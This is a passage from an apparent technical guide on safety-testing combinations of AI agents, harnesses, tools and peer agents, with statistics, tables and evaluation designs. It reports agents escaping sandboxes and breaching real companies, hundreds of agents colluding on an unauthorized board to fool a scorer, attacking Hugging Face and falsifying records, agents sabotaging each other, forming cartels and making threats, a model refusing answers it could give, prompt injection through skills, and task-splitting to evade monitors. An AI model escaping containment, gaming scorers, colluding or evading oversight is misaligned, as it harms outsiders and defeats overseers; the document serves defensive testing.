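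They also found that testing with a short description of a skill is a poor substitute for testing with the skill's files. In a first set of 81 trials, 27 per model, the models read only abstract descriptions of two capabilities. Sonnet 4.6 attempted the forbidden action in 10 trials, Haiku in four and Opus 4 in three. When the prompt contained the text of real skills, Sonnet made no attempts in 80 trials. A developer who had used the descriptions to choose a host model would have ranked Sonnet as the least safe of the three.

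### Testing the host model and harness as a pair

The same model may behave differently in another harness, because harnesses differ in their standing instructions and in when they ask the user for permission. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running the same 328 cases on every combination of four harnesses and five host models. The table gives the share of runs that were unsafe:

| Host model | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
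|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.6% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 59.8% | 58.2% | 61.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 51.2% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 51.2% |

Switching DeepSeek-V4-Pro from Hermes to OpenClaw reduced unsafe runs by 12 points. The same switch increased them by 4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and hardly changed them for GPT-5.5. A tester couldn't have predicted these results by giving each harness and each model a separate safety score and adding the two.

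The host model clearly affects safety more than the harness does. Averaged over the harnesses, the models range from about 49% to 83% unsafe, while the harnesses, averaged over the models, range only from 66% to 71%. Zhou and colleagues therefore overstate the case a little when they conclude that safety depends on how the harness and model work together and not on either alone. Each case ran only once per pairing, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance. The 13-point gap between Claude Code and Codex for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is harder to dismiss and is large enough to change a release decision.

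Some of the lower unsafe rates also look better than they should. With Qwen3.7-Plus in Claude Code, 78 of the 328 runs either gave no clear verdict or had no confirmed contact with the planted content. Excluding those runs raises the unsafe share from 46.3% to 60.8%.

The type of component that carries the malicious content may matter too. Instructions hidden in an easily overlooked place led to unsafe behaviour in 98.7% of runs when they were part of a skill, but in 46.5% when they came from an MCP server or similar tool service. Part of this gap could reflect differences in the tasks and the intended harm. When Zhou and colleagues compared cases with the same task, method of persuasion and harm, the rate of unsafe behaviour still differed between carrier types by an average of about 41 percentage points. But each comparison had only about two cases, each run once, so two equally dangerous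 carriers could differ that much by chance. Running each case several times would have helped show whether the difference was real.

Testing every pairing of harness and model takes many runs. With 20 tasks and ten runs of each, the four arms for one pair of components take 800 runs, and repeating them for 20 pairings takes 16,000. A developer who releases an agent with a fixed model and harness needs to test only that pairing. A developer who lets customers choose could limit the choices, or run the full set of combinations on the most common pairing and then only the combinations with the worst results on the other pairings. The second option could miss a combination that is harmful only on a less common pairing.

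### Keeping the test away from real systems

A combination test checks whether an agent will do harm when given the means, so the sandbox must keep the agent away from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, another company's test environment and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a configuration error had given the models internet access.

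The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access and found that six were affected, or about one in 23,500. These runs tested hacking ability, so the rate for ordinary combination tests is probably lower. Still, failures this rare are easy to miss unless someone looks for them. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, and identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in the records for months, so a routine search of the logs for outside connections would probably have found it much earlier.

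The models mistakenly believed they were still in a simulation. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, adds that the three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. An agent may take risks in an obvious simulation that it wouldn't take in deployment, so an unrealistic test can give the wrong harm rate. Testers also can't rely on an agent to notice that it has left the sandbox and stop.

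Correct settings may not be enough either. In OpenAI's case, bne IntelliNews reports, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. Wang and colleagues recommend restricting network traffic with a barrier outside the agent's software and keeping long-lived credentials out of the environment. Their test program also has a built-in check for outgoing traffic, but they treat it as an alarm, not a barrier. They also don't rely on the web address in the request being unregistered, presumably because somebody could register it later.

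Zhou and colleagues used fake data and controlled services. Their containers could reach the public internet even though none of the tasks required it, which makes the sandbox weaker, particularly when agents read malicious instructions. Feng and colleagues show how to make a closed environment fairly realistic. Each of their sandboxes has its own working email, code-hosting, payment, messaging and search services, which the agents use through 72 tools. For example, an agent can send a real email to a test mailbox, and the checking program can then confirm that it arrived.

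The tester should check containment with all the components installed, since a combination may open a way out that no component has alone. A simple script inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside server that the tester controls. If the script connects, the tester shouldn't start the runs.

Components that depend on a company's online service are harder to contain because they don't work in a closed network. The tester can record the service's responses in advance and replay them, but the recordings won't cover requests that nobody anticipated. Allowing traffic to that one service gives more realistic results, but the agent could also use the connection to send data out, so the sandbox should then contain only invented data and test accounts.

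## Testing whether added tools make an agent less reliable

A new tool can pass every safety test and still make an agent worse at its job. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* introduced the term "tool-space interference" for this problem. The term covers failed tasks, longer runs, higher costs and poor recovery from errors.

Microsoft's example is Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share a task. The system can already use GitHub through a web browser or the command line. Adding GitHub's MCP server gives it a third route, so it has to choose among three at every step. The routes also don't share state. If one agent switches to another branch of the code in the browser, the terminal stays on the old branch, and the next agent may edit the wrong version.

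### What Microsoft counted on 1,470 servers

Microsoft collected MCP servers from two public registries and kept 1,470 after removing duplicates and servers that were empty or failed to launch. A program listed each server's tools, and GPT-4.1 planned test calls. No agent attempted a real task, so the counts describe only the servers. Any evidence of harm to agents comes from other studies that Microsoft cites.

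| Problem | What Microsoft counted | Evidence of an effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Too many tools | Most servers have four or fewer, but one has 256 | A cited study: performance up to 85% lower for some models |
| Long outputs | Half the tools return 98 tokens or fewer, but one averages 557,766 | A cited study: performance up to 91% lower |
| Duplicate names | 775 tools share a name with another, and 32 servers have a tool called "search" | None measured |
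| Overlapping purposes | More than 20 similar names for tools related to web search | None measured |
| Differing error formats | 3,536 of 5,983 results without an error flag looked like errors | None measured |

No experiment is needed to see that some of these features cause trouble. GPT-5 had a context window of 400,000 tokens, so one call to the tool with the longest output would overflow it unless the harness shortened the result.

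The effect of a duplicate tool name depends on the harness. OpenAI's agent software stops with an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to tell the tools apart. Both servers would have a "search" tool in only about one of every 2,200 random pairs from the survey, but people who install several search servers will see duplicate names much more often.

The error count probably overstates the problem in normal use. Many popular servers need a login, which limited what the survey could test, and GPT-4.1 both planned the calls and judged the results. Still, some of the error messages would be useless to any agent. When one web search tool failed, it returned only the text "error: job".

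### How a new tool changes the use of old ones

The host model reads the descriptions of all its tools before each decision, so a new description can change which of the old tools it picks. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) distinguish calls to the wrong tool from calls that come too early. For example, if the task is to find an email and draft a reply, only the search tool is useful at first, because the agent needs the email's ID before it can read or answer the email. The tools for drafting, sending and archiving all fit the request, but it is too early to call them.

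Models also call tools that don't fit the request. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool in 19.8% of cases where only irrelevant tools were available.

A tool can make an agent less reliable even if the agent never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions that they could answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They then repeated the questions with a related tool that couldn't supply the answer, such as one that looks up current astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

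Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer.

Other models' scores barely changed. GPT-OSS 20B lost about one point and Grok 4.1 Fast lost none. Chance can't explain a drop of 76 points over 500 questions, even though each question ran only once per condition. A bigger limitation is that the experiment compared no tools with one tool. Adding an eleventh tool to an agent that already has ten may have a different effect.

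A short instruction saying that tools are optional and don't restrict what the model may answer recovered most of the loss, raising Llama 3.3 70B from 38.0% to 83.6%. However, it also reduced how often GPT-OSS 20B used the tool on questions that needed it, from 94.4% to 72.4%. A tester who adds an instruction to fix one problem should therefore rerun all the tasks.

### Larger tool sets

*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, finance and customer service. A run passed only if both the answer and the sequence of tool calls were correct. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2 in scenarios with one tool to 62.3 in those with seven.

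This comparison is good evidence that complicated tasks are harder, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an extra tool, because the scenarios with seven tools are different tasks from the scenarios with one. The seven-tool tasks may score lower because they need more steps. The same model's score fell from 82.3 in scenarios with one sequential step to 51.2 in those with seven steps.

In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models maths problems with the tools needed to solve them, then kept the problems the same and added five unnecessary tools from the same area of maths. Claude 4.6's score fell from 98.4% to 97.8%, GPT-5's stayed at 99.2%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 57.9% to 55.3%. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved by a point.

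These losses are small, but the strong models could solve most of the problems without tools. GPT-5 called a tool on only about one problem in 20, so it rarely had to choose between tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy hardly changed, but it went from using a tool on 5.4% of problems to 18.9%, a change that a tester who recorded only accuracy would have missed.

Much larger tool sets cause more trouble, though not for every model. In *LongFuncEval* (2025), nearly all the models got worse as the tool list grew to 120,000 tokens, but GPT-4o declined only slightly. In *MCPVerse* (2025), three models improved with a larger set and the others declined. Some of the steepest declines probably occurred because the providers limited how many tools a model could receive in the normal way, so the researchers had to describe the tools in the prompt. A tester who sees a sudden drop should check for such a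 limit before concluding that the new tool caused it.

### The same abilities in different packages

A new tool can change an agent's reliability even if it adds no new ability. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents roughly the same abilities in six different set-ups. The simplest had only bash, a tool for running commands. Four others added something to bash: simple tools for viewing, searching and editing files; a search tool that accepts requests in plain English; a list for tracking hypotheses; or a scratchpad. The sixth replaced bash with Python. Three models attempted 65 software problems ten times in each set-up, making 11,700 runs in total.

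The average success rates were similar, but consistency varied. The researchers measured it with pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same problem all succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, then:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose one agent solves half its problems every time and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem in five of ten attempts. Both have a success rate of 50%. But the first has a pass^5 of 0.5, and the second has a pass^5 of 1/252, or about 0.004. Users can learn what to trust the first agent with, whereas the second could fail on anything.

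| Host model | Bash only, pass^5 | With simple file tools | With plain-English search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.051 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The file tools helped all three models, most of all Qwen, which made far fewer broken edits and malformed commands with them. Xu and colleagues repeated this comparison with 30 attempts per problem for Qwen and Kimi, and the gains persisted.

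The search tool made Kimi less consistent and Sonnet slightly more consistent. These differences are less certain. Kimi's loss of 0.03 is equivalent to two of the 65 problems going from always solved to never solved, and the researchers didn't repeat that comparison with more attempts.

Changes in input token use didn't match changes in consistency. The file tools increased input tokens by 20% for both Kimi and Sonnet but reduced them by 32% for Qwen. Kimi and Sonnet had been combining several operations in one command, and with the file tools they spread the same work over more steps.

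### Adding one component at a time

The practical test is a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work:

1. Choose a fixed set of tasks. Include some that need the new component, some that need the existing tools and some that need no tools.
2. Run each task several times with the current components, resetting the environment before every run.
3. Add one component and change nothing else.
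4. Repeat the runs and compare the results for each group of tasks.
5. Compare them with the original agent too, not just with the previous version.

The last step catches gradual decline. If a developer accepts any loss of up to two points, ten additions that each cause a one-point loss will all pass, and the agent will end up ten points worse.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) has a useful safeguard for the first step. It includes a task in the test only if a separate program can solve it, since a broken task could be mistaken for a failing agent. Keeping everything else fixed includes keeping the tool list in the same order, because LongFuncEval found that the position of the correct tool affects accuracy. It also includes keeping the harness's settings the same, because *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that they can change task success.

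The tester should compare four things:

- **Task success:** the average rate and its consistency across runs.
- **Wrong-tool calls:** calls that can't help with the task, or that come too early.
- **Cost:** tokens, steps and time.
- **Harmful errors:** leaks, unauthorized changes and similar outcomes.

Counting wrong-tool calls requires a list of acceptable tools for each task, because two tools may do the job equally well. Naik and colleagues dropped scenarios with several equally valid paths. This makes scoring easier but probably also removes many of the cases where overlapping tools cause confusion.

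Adding tools almost certainly adds some overhead, because each tool's description takes up space in the prompt. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that the prompt grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools, and reports that the coding assistants Cursor and Cline allow at most 40 tools at once.

A test with more tasks can detect smaller losses in reliability. In *Eta Given Delta*, Iskandar and Gamez (2026) removed tools from an agent that repairs software instead of adding them. The full agent could read system logs, team discussions and project tickets. GPT-5.3-Codex solved eight of 25 tasks with all three sources, nine with only the logs, and six with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine, nine and five under the same conditions.

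The logs seem to help, but 25 tasks are too few to be conclusive. If each task counts once as a pass or a fail, at least six would have to switch from pass to fail, even if none switched back, before an ordinary sign test found the drop significant at the 5% level. That is a drop of 24 percentage points, and most developers would want to detect much smaller ones.

This procedure measures the effect of adding a tool to one particular set of tools. If the agent then succeeds less often, the four-arm comparison can show which existing tool conflicts with the new one.

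### An invented example: a second search tool

Suppose an office assistant can search company documents, and its developer wants to add a web search tool. The test has 100 tasks with ten runs of each, before and after the change. All the numbers are invented:

| Tasks | Success | Runs with a wrong-tool call | Average tokens | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that need the web | 10% → 85% | 30% → 5% | 12,000 → 15,000 | 0 → 0 |
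| 40 that need company documents | 90% → 80% | 3% → 14% | 10,000 → 13,000 | 0 → 6 |
| 40 that need no search | 95% → 89% | 2% → 9% | 4,000 → 5,000 | 0 → 0 |

Overall success rose from 76.0% to 84.6%, but it fell on the 80 tasks that did not need the tool. A developer who looked only at the total would approve the tool, yet if 5% of real requests need the web, 50% need company documents and 45% need no search, adding the tool would lower overall success from about 88% to 84%.

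To find the cause, the tester could replace the web search tool with an unrelated one with a description of the same length. If success on the document tasks recovers, the two search tools are probably too similar, and a clearer name and description may help. If success stays low, the longer tool list is a more likely cause.

The six harmful errors need separate attention. In those runs, the agent typed the name of a confidential project into the public search engine while looking for a company document. A better description might make this rarer, but it wouldn't prevent it.

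### When lost reliability becomes a safety problem

An agent that picks the wrong search tool and then tries the right one only wastes time and money. Picking the wrong tool is more serious when nobody can undo the result. Babu and Iyer's test includes tools that send emails, delete files and share documents alongside safer ones. An agent that sends an email instead of saving a draft has also picked the wrong tool, but the recipient may read the email before anyone notices the mistake.

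Skipping a step is dangerous when the step is a safeguard. In GuardianAgentBench, between 46% and 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures, and about 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's, came from not making a required call. Creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts, one of the benchmark's examples, is only annoying, but skipping a fraud check before a payment is the same kind of failure. Naik and colleagues don't report how many of the missing calls were safeguards, so a tester should mark the safeguards in advance and count separately how often the agent skips them.

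If a backup tool reports a failure as ordinary text instead of flagging it as an error, an agent might treat the backup as complete and delete the original files. Attackers could also exploit confusion between tools by publishing one with a trusted tool's name or an unusually attractive description.

Adding a tool may also make an agent break its rules more often. Paturi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which adding tools led to more policy violations even though the prompts were identical.

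Checking each proposed tool call can catch some of these mistakes before they take effect. Naik and colleagues added checks for missing steps, invalid inputs and unnecessary calls to an agent that had failed 151 scenarios and passed 429. The checks fixed 30 of the failures but left the other 121, and they caused two scenarios that had passed to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the scenarios, performed the checks and judged the results, so the checks might do less well on tasks from another source. For actions that nobody can undo, requiring a person's approval or removing the tool is safer than relying on these checks.

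## Testing agents that will work with other agents

Unlike a tool, which waits for a call and returns a result, a second agent adapts to what has happened so far, so a tester can't record its replies once and replay them in every arm. It also sends messages of its own, which the first agent's host model may treat as instructions. It may work for another owner, in which case the tester can't read the owner's instructions to it. There may also be many copies of it, which are likely to make the same mistakes.

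Testers can still compare isolated and combined arms. In the isolated arms, each agent interacts with a harmless stand-in, a scripted partner that gives plain replies. In the combined arm, the two agents interact with each other. The tester will probably need more runs than for a pair of tools, because both agents' behavior now varies.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

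Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one model on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers built in the disagreement, the result doesn't measure how often such clashes happen on real roads. It does show that testing one agent alone can miss the problem, since each model could follow its own country's rule perfectly and still block the emergency vehicle. A useful control is to pair each model with a copy of itself. If the copies clear the road and the mixed pair doesn't, the clash of rules caused the failure, not a general loss of skill from the training.

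Conflict occurs when agents have partly different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents in one codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop or shut down the others, and some used self-replicating malware for sabotage. They could instead have made separate copies of the code or asked which language the user preferred. A tester can count how often agents disable each other, overwrite each other's work or ask a person to decide. As a control, the tester can give the same agents the same target language, since any damage they still do to each other's work is miscoordination.

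Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete or work independently. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses run by agents, Claude formed illegal cartels. It also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

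To test for a cartel, a tester can have several agents sell the same product, with and without the ability to message each other. Suppose the product costs $1.00 to supply and sells for $1.20 without messages but $1.80 with them. The messages probably helped the sellers keep prices up. Sellers can also learn to match prices without messages, by watching each other, so the tester should compare both prices with the price in a competitive market.

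A cartel raises its members' profits, so a test that scores only the agents' success would count this case as a good result. Whether an exchange of information is teamwork or collusion can depend on whether the agents work for the same company. Before the runs begin, the tester therefore has to write down which kinds of cooperation are acceptable.

### From one agent to a population

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance for organizations that control all the agents in a system. The report, from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, proposes four increasingly realistic stages: simplified simulations, sandbox tests, a pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. Testers who also add agents step by step can more easily see how many agents it takes for a problem to appear.

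| Stage | What to run | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The agent with scripted messages from peers | False claims and improper requests it accepts, and which cases each model gets wrong |
| Pair | Two live agents, including two copies of one | Harm, misread messages, and success compared with one agent doing the whole job |
| Small group | Agents in their intended roles | How far a planted error spreads, and results for the group as a whole |
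| Simulated population | As many agents as the real system might have | Prices, total benefit, and the share of agents that join in a harmful act |
| Limited pilot | A small real deployment | The same outcomes, plus every human intervention |

Testers can find some group failures by testing a single agent. To find out how easily an agent gives way to its peers, the tester can take questions it answers correctly alone and ask them again, adding invented wrong answers from other agents. The tester then measures how often the agent abandons a correct answer, and how many wrong peers it takes to change the agent's answer.

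Failures that copies of a model share are just as easy to find. Reid and colleagues give the example of five agents that check payments for fraud. Suppose each agent misses 10% of 1,000 fraudulent payments, and an alert from any one agent stops a payment. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of all five missing the same payment would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the group would almost certainly catch every fraudulent payment. If all five miss the same 100 payments, those 100 get through. The tester only has to give each agent the same cases separately and count the cases they all miss. Using models from different developers helps only if this count falls.

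Two agents can each behave sensibly and still misunderstand each other. In another of the report's constructed examples, an agent managing a power grid calls the grid "stable" during an outage, and an agent writing public announcements takes this to mean that the problem is over. A tester can deliberately include ambiguous terms and count how often the receiving agent asks what they mean. The tester can also have each agent predict the other's next action. Frequent errors suggest that the agents have wrong assumptions about each other.

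Reid and colleagues also recommend comparing the group with a single agent on the parts of the task that one agent can do. If one agent does the whole job as well as the group, there is little reason to accept the extra risks of using a group.

In a small group of agents, the tester can plant one error and follow its effects. In a supply chain with agents for forecasting, purchasing, production and delivery, a misread sales figure could lead to unnecessary materials, overtime and transport. The tester adds up the cost of the error and measures how long a human manager takes to trace it to its source.

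Results from tests on pairs of agents can be used to make a rough estimate of whether an error will spread through a larger group. If an agent accepts a false claim from a peer with probability *q*, and each agent reports to *k* others, then one mistaken agent misleads *q* × *k* others on average. With *q* at 20% and *k* at 3, that is 0.6, and the error tends to die out. With the same *q* and *k* at 10, it is 2, and the error can reach most of the group. This calculation assumes that an agent judges each message independently. If agents are more likely to believe a claim that several peers repeat, the error will spread further, which is a reason to vary the number of peers in the single-agent test.

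Some harms are visible only when someone examines the agents' records together. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with one agent that keeps shelves full and another that preserves cash. The cash agent requires approval for large orders, so the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999, just below the limit. Both agents meet their targets, and their separate logs show no problem, but the company loses its bulk discounts, which shows up only in its total costs.

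People can also exploit this gap. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring by dividing a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate Claude agents. Testers can check for this by dividing a forbidden task among several agents and comparing a monitor that reads each log separately with one that reads them all together.

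**Simulated populations.** *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduces an open-source simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves two particular dishes and has free parking. At first, it doesn't know which businesses can help or what they charge, and the businesses' agents don't know the customer's budget. The agents can search, send messages, check for new ones, propose orders and pay. The customers and businesses, which include Mexican restaurants and building contractors, are all invented.

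The best models came close to the greatest possible total benefit, but only when the search system worked ideally. Performance fell sharply as the scale increased. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If that means the first of two equally good offers wins 10 to 30 times as often as the second, it wins 91% to 97% of sales.

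This bias is hard to see in one customer's log, because the first offer may have been a good one. A tester can detect it by presenting the same offers in random order and adding up the sales. In a real market, the bias would give businesses a reason to answer faster instead of offering something better. The experiments date from October 2025, and newer models may be less biased, but the random-order test is easy enough to repeat on any model.

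A simulation can also leave out whatever causes failures in practice. To allow for this, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate *p* by a safety factor *n*. With a rate of 0.5% and a factor of 4, the tester would plan for 2%. This makes the uncertainty about the simulation explicit, but their only advice on choosing *n* is to make it larger for more complex settings. If the simulation produces no failures, the adjusted rate is zero whatever the factor, so the tester should instead start from the highest failure rate consistent with the results.

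The main problem with a limited pilot is that people watch it more closely than they will watch the full system. If a supervisor settles a dispute between two agents, the pilot looks better than the unsupervised system would. The tester should log each intervention and ask what would have happened without it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on very large groups of agents comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, meaning to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, the machine-learning platform. Two of the investigators work for METR,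 which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

Most of the agents that joined were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks in the test were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and many of these agents had been given such tasks. A group test should therefore include some such tasks and check what the agents do next, because a test in which every task has an honest solution could easily miss this behaviour.

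The number of agents in a test matters partly because one agent is enough to start a group. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a forbidden channel that others then use. The earlier formula for adding up small risks gives about a 0.1% chance that at least one agent does so in a group of ten, and about an 86% chance in a group of 20,000. A small trial would almost certainly not reveal the problem. The real rate may well have been higher than one in 10,000, since agents in the July runs set up at least two channels independently. OpenAI had also erased an earlier board only days before.

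Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it. But about 95% of the participating agents were copies of one internal research model, so this is closer to one model making the same choice hundreds of times than to hundreds of separate judgements. A tester who wants to know how a mixed population would behave needs to test several models and should report the results for each.

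It is also unclear how much the group changed its members. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have gathered agents that were inclined to misbehave anyway. The share that joined is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary agent would do. A controlled test could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same impossible task and the same chance to break a rule under four conditions:

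- no message board
- a board with only neutral messages
- a board on which one peer is already breaking the rule
- a board on which many peers are

If rule-breaking is equally common in all four, the problem lies in the individual agents. If it rises with the number of peers, the group is making them worse. Messages can also restrain agents. In one case, an agent asked the board whether to email a real person to gain access to data, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it.

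None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some agents saw no easy way to alert one. A test should therefore give agents a working channel for reports, because a reporting rate of zero means little if agents have nowhere to send reports.

Wijk and colleagues would have missed much of the agents' organization if they had read the logs one at a time. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent, often through other agents. The researchers could see this only by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, apparently as small trials, so a tester should keep a separate record that the agents can't alter.

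The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught a number of errors in these agents' analysis and couldn't rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading. The broad counts are probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did.

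Isolation also failed in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories. Such contact is a danger to outsiders, and it also undermines the statistics because runs that influence each other can't count as separate evidence. The containment check described earlier should also cover whether agents in one run can leave anything that agents in another can read.

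### Which partners to test against

An agent that books travel or buys supplies will deal with agents that its developer has never seen. Good performance with familiar partners is a weak guide to how it will do with these agents, because the best action can depend on what the partner does. In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, an agent can play a strategy that guarantees it a minimum result against any opponent. Hammond and colleagues note that this guarantee doesn't extend to settings where both sides can gain. For example, the best side of the road to drive on depends on which side other drivers use.

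No stand-in agent is as well understood as the index drugs in drug testing, so the tester needs a varied panel. A reasonable one would include:

- a copy of the agent under test
- a capable agent from another developer
- a simple program that follows fixed rules
- a cooperative agent that has outdated information or loses messages
- an agent with a hidden goal that partly conflicts
- an agent that tries to deceive or take control of its partner

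A copy of the agent is the easiest test partner to obtain but gives the least typical results. Because the two share conventions and blind spots, they are less likely to misunderstand each other but also less likely to catch some errors.

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows why the panel needs both friendly and hostile partners. It ran 1,840 simulations of 92 scenarios, with language models playing users who had private goals, some harmless and some malicious. The friendly users often supplied information that helped the agent avoid a mistake, while the malicious ones tricked it into harmful actions. The larger of two Llama 3.1 models did better than the smaller one with friendly users but had trouble with malicious ones. The models are now old, but the design would work equally well with agents in place of the users. The tester gives each partner a goal hidden from the agent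 under test and lists the safe and harmful outcomes for each scenario.

Testers should report results separately for each partner. An average harm rate of 1% across six partners could mean 1% with each, or 6% with one and none with the others. It also helps to withhold one or two partners from the developers until the final test. Otherwise the developers may adjust the agent until it works well with the test partners, without making it work better with other agents.

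### Who can test a combination that no one owns

Reid and colleagues leave systems with several owners to future work, and published test results don't cover them adequately. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the documents developers release with new models contained only two kinds of multi-agent test: Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

Two companies can test their agents together without revealing how the agents work. In Magentic Marketplace, each agent runs as a separate program and communicates with the market through a fixed interface, so the market doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings. A company could connect its agent to a shared test in the same way and keep its model and instructions private. The agent would need the same settings as the version customers use. The other company would have to trust that the settings match or ask an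 outside assessor to confirm it.

The operator of a marketplace is probably best placed to run such tests, because it can see both sides' messages and payments and can require a test before an agent joins. However, it may earn money from each sale and so have little reason to look for collusion that raises prices. An independent body wouldn't have that conflict of interest, but it would need access that it can't demand by itself.

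The Hugging Face investigation shows how much access investigators need. OpenAI owned all the attacking agents, so it could provide about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. Even then, the work took six days on OpenAI's premises and roughly $400,000 of computing credits, and OpenAI set the dates and agreed which questions were in scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to establish, among other things, whether copies of a model colluded, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If the agents had belonged to 50 companies, each company would have held only part of the record. Companies whose agents deal with each other could agree beforehand to label messages in a common way, keep them for a fixed period and release them to a named investigator after an incident.

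Until such arrangements exist, a developer can test its own agent against stand-ins for other agents and limit what messages from unknown agents can cause it to do. For example, the developer could let unknown agents ask for a price but require a person's approval before its own agent pays them or sends them a file.

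## Deciding how large an interaction is too large

Test runs give a harm rate for each arm. The tester then has to decide whether the components interact and whether the combination does too much harm to release. These decisions are separate because components may interact strongly but do little harm, and a combination may do too much harm without any interaction if one component is faulty.

### Four ways to compare harm rates

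Let p(0) be the harm rate with neither component, p(A) and p(B) the rates with one of them, and p(AB) the rate with both. The usual measures are:

- **Risk difference:** p(AB) − p(0)
- **Risk ratio:** p(AB) / p(0)
- **Interaction contrast:** p(AB) − p(A) − p(B) + p(0)
- **Bliss excess:** p(AB) − [1 − (1 − p(A)) × (1 − p(B)) / (1 − p(0))]

The difference and the ratio show how much harm the pair adds, but a single faulty component can raise both. The contrast removes the effect each component has alone. It adds p(0) back because p(A) and p(B) both include the baseline, so subtracting them removes it twice. Suppose 10% of runs cause harm with neither component, 12% with A alone and 15% with B alone. A adds two percentage points and B adds five, so without an interaction the pair should reach 17%. The contrast is then 17 − 12 − 15 + 10 = 0.

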